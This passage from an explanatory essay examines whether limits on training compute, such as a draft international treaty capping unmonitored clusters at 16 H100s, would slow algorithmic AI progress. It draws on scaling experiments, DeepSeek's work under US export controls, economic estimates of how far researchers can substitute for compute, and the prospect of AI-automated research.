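| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embedding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
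| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two dependent methods did better in the larger model, as the classification predicts, but neither reached a gain of 1. The combined gain of the independent methods fell by almost half when model size only doubled, even though their gain should not depend on size. Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000. A method that only speeds up early learning would look better in such a test than in a complete run.

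One of the results also contradicts the paper's definition of gain. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unmodified model. It must therefore have reached the unmodified model's final loss within the same number of steps, so its gain by the paper's formula should be at least 1, but the paper gives 0.964. If the losses are right, sparse attention was harmful in the smaller model and clearly helpful in the larger one, and the test supports the classification better than the published gains suggest.

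The evidence is weakest for mixture-of-experts and the transformer, the two methods with the largest gains, because Sanderson and colleagues tested neither. They say that mixture-of-experts helps most above 10²³ FLOP, but Google had measured a roughly twelvefold gain in 2017 with a model that took less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. To support putting the transformer in this group, they cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes. In the MIT experiments on text, however, the transformer was already ahead in the smallest comparison. Multi-query attention is on the list because it speeds up text generation, which matters more in large models. It made generation twelve times faster in its original test, but it was not meant to save training compute.

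### Finding a method and benefiting from it

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author of the Chicago work, concluded from it that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He attributed perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to compute-dependent methods. The 99% figure roughly agrees with the MIT study, but his first claim does not fit the transformer, whose inventors used one machine with eight chips. The Chicago paper is more cautious, and says that researchers may often discover compute-dependent methods in smaller experiments.

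A method's slope determines how much it helps in a large run, but a small lab can find the method only if it already beats the old one at a size the lab can train. The two MIT lines cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in a hundredth of a second. Any realistic test in 2017 would therefore have used more compute than that, and the transformer would have done better, provided the researchers built it well.

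The Chinchilla correction was harder to find because following OpenAI's scaling law cost little until training budgets grew much larger. Byrnes thinks this helps explain why the correction took until 2022. By then the mistake had become expensive, so a company that could afford the sweep of training runs had a strong reason to do it.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about whether AI could speed up its own development, objects that labs can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. Both points fit the history of the transformer, but Josephson's matters more for methods that start out worse than the ones they replace.

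### Good methods that fail small tests

Suppose a new design improves on the transformer's slope as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's, but the new design's line crosses the transformer's at 10²² FLOP. A lab with eight H100s could run a test at 10²⁰ FLOP in three and a half hours at rated speed. It would find that the new design needs six times as much compute as the transformer, and would probably drop it. At 10²² FLOP, which would take the lab two weeks, the two designs would tie. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the new design would be 36 times as efficient as the transformer.

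The lab could avoid this mistake by testing at several sizes. The new design would need 36 times as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 15 times as much at 10¹⁹ and six times as much at 10²⁰. This shrinking disadvantage would be a reason to continue, but the lab would still have to project the trend across another two orders of magnitude to reach the break-even point, and the disadvantage might stop shrinking before then. Sparse and multi-query attention both showed such a trend in the Chicago tests, but two model sizes are too few to establish whether it would continue.

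Poor implementation can also easily erase a new method's small advantage over an old one that researchers have tuned for years, as reportedly happened with the first transformers. Forethought argues that more compute makes such discoveries easier, because at today's scales even a badly built transformer would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of the 1,000 times of a well-built one. A researcher with a large cluster could then recognise the idea with less skill or luck.

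Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said, according to Epoch AI, that many ideas look good at small scale but stop working at large scale. A small lab that adopts such an idea loses little, since it works at the sizes the lab uses. Discarding a method that helps only large models also does the lab no direct harm, but then nobody with more compute hears about the method.

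Nobody knows how many good methods researchers have discarded this way, because they rarely publish ideas they abandon. Large companies have the same problem. Sanderson and colleagues quote Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing how the company's researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the ones that work at medium scale, and take the survivors into larger experiments. A method that fails the first tests never reaches the later ones, though Google can run those first tests at a larger scale than a university can.

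## What the record implies if every lab were small

If a law had limited every AI developer to a small lab's compute, researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's dataset as they published them. Barnett tried two limits, one capping a project's total FLOP at what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and the other capping its hardware at eight H100s.

This method treats every project above the line as lost, although a researcher with eight chips can run the chips for longer or test smaller networks. Barnett also suggests that a FLOP cap could work as a renewable budget, for instance 10²¹ FLOP a month. The published experiments behind the median innovation with measurable compute would then take about three months, and Meta's work on multi-token prediction would take 32 years. Such a budget would delay most innovations and effectively rule out only the largest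 projects. However, these estimates leave out failed attempts, which would also use up part of the budget.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures.

### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 H100s

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a combination. Barnett and the other authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt, possibly for decades, progress towards AI that is far better than people at every cognitive task. The table compares the draft agreement's limits with Barnett's data.

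| Limit | What the draft does with it | Innovations within it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans larger training runs | 36 of 36 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bans larger runs that train an existing model further | Not comparable |
| 10²² FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring for larger runs | 24 of 36 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Allows larger clusters only in monitored facilities | 15 of 23 with a hardware figure |

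Eight innovations exceeded the hardware limit, two of them (GPipe and ZeRO-Offload) by less than 3%. The other six are methods for training across many chips. The true share within the limit is probably lower than 15 of 23, because most of the innovations that used the most compute have no hardware figure.

The FLOP counts are project totals, but the limits apply to single runs. DeepMind's Chinchilla sweep took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times the monitoring threshold, though its average run took 2.6 × 10²⁰. A lab could therefore repeat most or all of the sweep without asking for approval. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", which might close this gap, but the draft does not specify whether a sweep for a scaling law would count as one.

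Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. At that speed, they could match the total computation of all the published experiments behind the 36 innovations in about three years. Including unpublished work might make that total 20 times larger. But many groups could own 16 chips each, and 60 such groups could together do 20 times the published total in a year.

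The draft would also let people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and had openly released many of them. Governments could not recall those copies, so the draft limits how much further anyone may train them. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero would have stayed below 10²³ FLOP only if its chips ran at less than about 28% of their rated speed. The training also used 512 chips, so it would have had to happen in a monitored facility.

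### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues do not expect limits on chips to work for long if research continues. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to five after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same effect. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong. A single invention as useful as the transformer could also undo about two years of tightening at once, and an approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start.

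The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Eight sites with 16 H100s each could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, instead of the two years one site would need. To make this harder, the draft limits an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is still enough to train a model of up to 80 billion parameters in the ordinary way, before counting intermediate results.

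Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. If someone discovered a better method on a small machine, they could not legally test it in a run that large until the authorities added it to the list.

To enforce the research rules, governments would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and protect whistleblowers. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor. It acknowledges that a project with a few people and ordinary hardware would be harder to find. Keller Jordan's early tests of Muon, which took seconds on one A100, would have been almost impossible to detect.

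### Why progress might continue

The inventors of the transformer, AdamW, rotary embedding and FlashAttention could all have done their original experiments within the draft's limits. If governments limited chips but left research unrestricted, groups like theirs could keep publishing, and everyone could build on what is already known.

A shortage of computing power might also change what researchers look for. Much of the past decade's progress came from methods that help large training runs most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may have happened because developers were building ever larger models and wanted methods to suit them. If computing power stayed limited, developers would have more reason to find ways to get more out of small runs, as some academic labs already do.

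The main reason for doubt is that methods have improved more slowly for small models than for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite the MIT study's estimates, which cover only pretraining, of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Patel and Han's small-scale experiment found a rate close to the lower figure, even with better data included. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 11 years to fall under a limit of 10²⁴, instead of a little over four. Falling under 10²², where nobody would be monitoring, would take 23 years instead of eight.

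Those slow rates come from years in which most of the money went into large models, so they may understate what a concentrated effort could do. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun made a small training run 35 times faster in two years, but largely with ideas that others had already published. If every lab were small, the field would use up that supply of ideas. The rates also leave out reinforcement learning, which has recently contributed a great deal.

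### Why progress might slow

Small groups have often depended on large ones to show that a method works at scale, as when Moonshot tested Muon. Under the draft, a company could still do a training run of that size, about 10²³ FLOP, in a monitored facility, but only with approved techniques. If every lab had only 16 chips, such a run would take more than ten weeks even at the optimistic speed above, and few groups would use all their chips for that long to test someone else's idea.

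However, a lab that may not train beyond 10²⁴ FLOP has little need to know how a method behaves at 10²⁶, because tests at the permitted scale are enough to improve permitted models. The lack of larger tests would matter most if somebody later broke the limit. A method that looked modest in small runs might help far more in a large one, as the transformer did, and no one would have measured the difference beforehand.

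No one could train new large base models, either. Most of the inexpensive reasoning models of 2025 started from models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers could keep using the large models already released and train smaller models on their answers. But the released models would become outdated, and no one could replace them with models of the same scale that had more knowledge or a better design.

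Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is a model's capability, A the quality of the methods and T the training compute, all in arbitrary units. If a law fixes T at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100, but improving A further does nothing. The formula is meant only as an illustration, and real progress is unlikely to stop so abruptly. Still, it shows how a limit on training compute could hold back capability even if researchers kept finding better methods.

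### DeepSeek under US export controls

DeepSeek is the closest real example of a strong lab with restricted hardware. From 2022, US export controls barred Nvidia from selling its most powerful chips in China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US government stopped sales of the H800 too in 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

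One of its best-known inventions, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when a model writes text. Suppose a model has 61 layers and 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, as in DeepSeek-V3. With a separate key and value for every head in every layer, ordinary attention would have to store

2 × 128 × 128 × 61 ≈ 2 million numbers

per token. At two bytes each, this comes to 4 megabytes per token, or 128 gigabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens.

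DeepSeek's method instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, c, for each token in each layer. A learned matrix U can turn this list back into the key for any head, and another matrix can do the same for the value. The program does not even have to rebuild the keys, because

q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

so it can transform the query q once and compare it directly with all the stored lists. Rotary embedding complicates this, since the rotation depends on a token's position and cannot be part of a fixed matrix. The model therefore stores another 64 numbers per layer that carry the position, and all the heads share them. Each token now takes up

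(512 + 64) × 61 ≈ 35,000 numbers

or 70 kilobytes, and the whole text takes up 2.2 gigabytes instead of 128. Grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values would need 8 gigabytes.

Any company with many users wants to save memory, so the export controls need not explain this invention. Noam Shazeer had proposed multi-query attention for the same purpose at Google, which had plenty of chips. DeepSeek needed a good deal of compute to show that the compression did not harm the model. Barnett puts the experiments at 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly four months on 16 H100s at the speed assumed for the treaty. Together, the five DeepSeek entries in his dataset would take 13 months on the same chips.

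Given enough time, a small lab could thus have matched the total computation in DeepSeek's published experiments, but it could not have built DeepSeek-V3. The 2,048 H800s used to train the model had 128 times the capacity of the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, and about 800 times that of the machine used for FlashAttention. The final training run would have taken more than six years on 16 H100s. The V3 paper also lists 199 authors, far more than a typical university group has.

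DeepSeek may since have obtained better chips. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 report by Unemployment Labs, describes numerical patterns in the parameters of six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies released from April 2026 onwards. The patterns match Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to export to China. They show how the companies created the models' starting values, which suggests but does not prove that the companies also used Blackwell chips for training.

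*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which is enough power for roughly a million H100s with their servers and cooling.

DeepSeek also wants more chips from Huawei. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that training on Chinese chips was a priority and that he expected deliveries from Huawei, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) describes the use of Huawei chips to refine a DeepSeek model, but adds that Chinese chipmakers have had more success running models than training them.

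Barnett argues that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the experiments. DeepSeek's record fits his view but is weak evidence for it, since the company was never as short of chips as a 16-chip lab would be. Tighter US restrictions may now provide a stricter test. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that the US government issued a rule in November 2026 against remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said tighter restrictions were already reducing access in the short term.

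### How far researchers can make up for missing compute

A lab that loses chips still has its researchers, who can choose experiments more carefully. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Researchers and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, a lab with many researchers and little compute gets little done.

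Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With 27 yearly observations, they got 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because larger models may need larger experiments, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace missing experiments at all.

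The difference matters greatly for a lab that loses 90% of its compute and keeps all its staff. The table assumes that compute and researchers have equal weight in producing research.

| Assumption | Research effort that remains |
|---|---|
| Substitutes, σ = 2.58 | 46% |
| Forecasters' estimate | 40% |
| Perfect complements, σ = 0 | 10% |

The middle row comes from forecasters who drew on interviews and surveys. They assume that ten times as much experimental compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, so a tenfold cut would leave about 40% of it. By a similar estimate, a fivefold cut would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress.

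The data behind the two values of σ are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. In their second version, this assumption means the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. They do not know which version is right.

Even the pessimistic version does not imply that research would stop under a worldwide limit, because the most advanced models would be smaller too. Sixteen H100s can perform 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year at the speed assumed in the treaty. If the best models such labs may build take 10²² FLOP, each lab could run 50 full-size experiments a year, or thousands at a hundredth of that size. A lab working on models of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 10,000 times as much compute to do the same.

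The forecasters' figure gives a much bleaker result when extended to a cut from 100,000 H100s to 16. That reduction of more than 6,000-fold would leave only about 3% of a lab's research effort. Their estimate describes modest changes at labs with plenty of compute, so it may not hold for a cut this large. It is also an estimate of how fast one lab works, whereas Barnett counted the past discoveries that would have fitted under a limit. Large labs would probably slow down a great deal, while groups that were already small would notice little change except that fewer new ideas and models came from elsewhere.

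The effect of a compute freeze also depends on when it starts. In one simulation, forecasters froze compute for training and experiments at the start of 2027, which delayed AI that could take over the work of programmers from 2030 to 2039. A freeze at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year, because developers had already done most of the necessary research. In both simulations, developers kept their existing chips.

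### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems can do research themselves, a lab needs fewer people but must have chips to run those systems. DeepSeek recommends 16 H800s for running R1, so a lab at the draft's hardware limit that followed this recommendation would have no chips left for experiments. The forecasters who expect a fivefold cut in compute to halve the pace of human research expect the same cut to make fully automated research about 3.5 times slower. Automation could therefore speed up research and also make a limit on chips more effective.

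The danger for a cap is that progress might speed itself up without any new chips. A better model finds better methods, which produce a still better model, and each cycle might take less time than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model ability made a lab's research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic engineers had reported that an early version of Claude Mythos made them four times as productive, and models had gained about 16 points since coding agents appeared. The gain per point was therefore

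4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9%. The economists think the engineers' figure is probably too high, so the true gain may have been lower. But they also think it has been rising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used a different model and reached a less reassuring result. Progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of simulations, with compute and the number of researchers held fixed. This required AI to take over a growing share of research tasks and to do more work per chip. Tadepalli's central estimate for the second condition was 1.07, barely above the required 1, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. He left out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a cap would create, so the chance in a world of small labs should be lower than 49%.

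Direct evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But METR's agents on the NanoGPT speedrun found the easy improvements quickly and made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, which a small lab could afford.

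This evidence weakens an assumption behind the treaty draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much just by running, so their draft lets large data centres keep serving those models under supervision. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use trained models as well as how they train new ones. Inspectors would then have to distinguish an AI agent that is improving a training method from one that is writing ordinary software, and they say it is unclear how hard that would be.
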